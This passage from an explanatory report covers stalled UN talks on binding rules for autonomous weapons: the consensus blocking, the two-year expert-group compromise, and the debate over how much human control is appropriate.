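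The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, however, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding instrument. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV says that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks, and that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop these weapons. Countries that distrust each other also have a practical reason to hesitate, because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a drone's software will wait for approval once a war begins.

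The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026.

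Even a binding text could leave open the hardest question, which is how much human control is appropriate. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that the regulatory discussions are about human control and hardly ever mention trust in the machine. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this wording, as under the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy, someone still has to decide what is appropriate in each case. Unless states agree on a treaty elsewhere first, each government will keep deciding for itself until at least 2028, including for weapons that target people.
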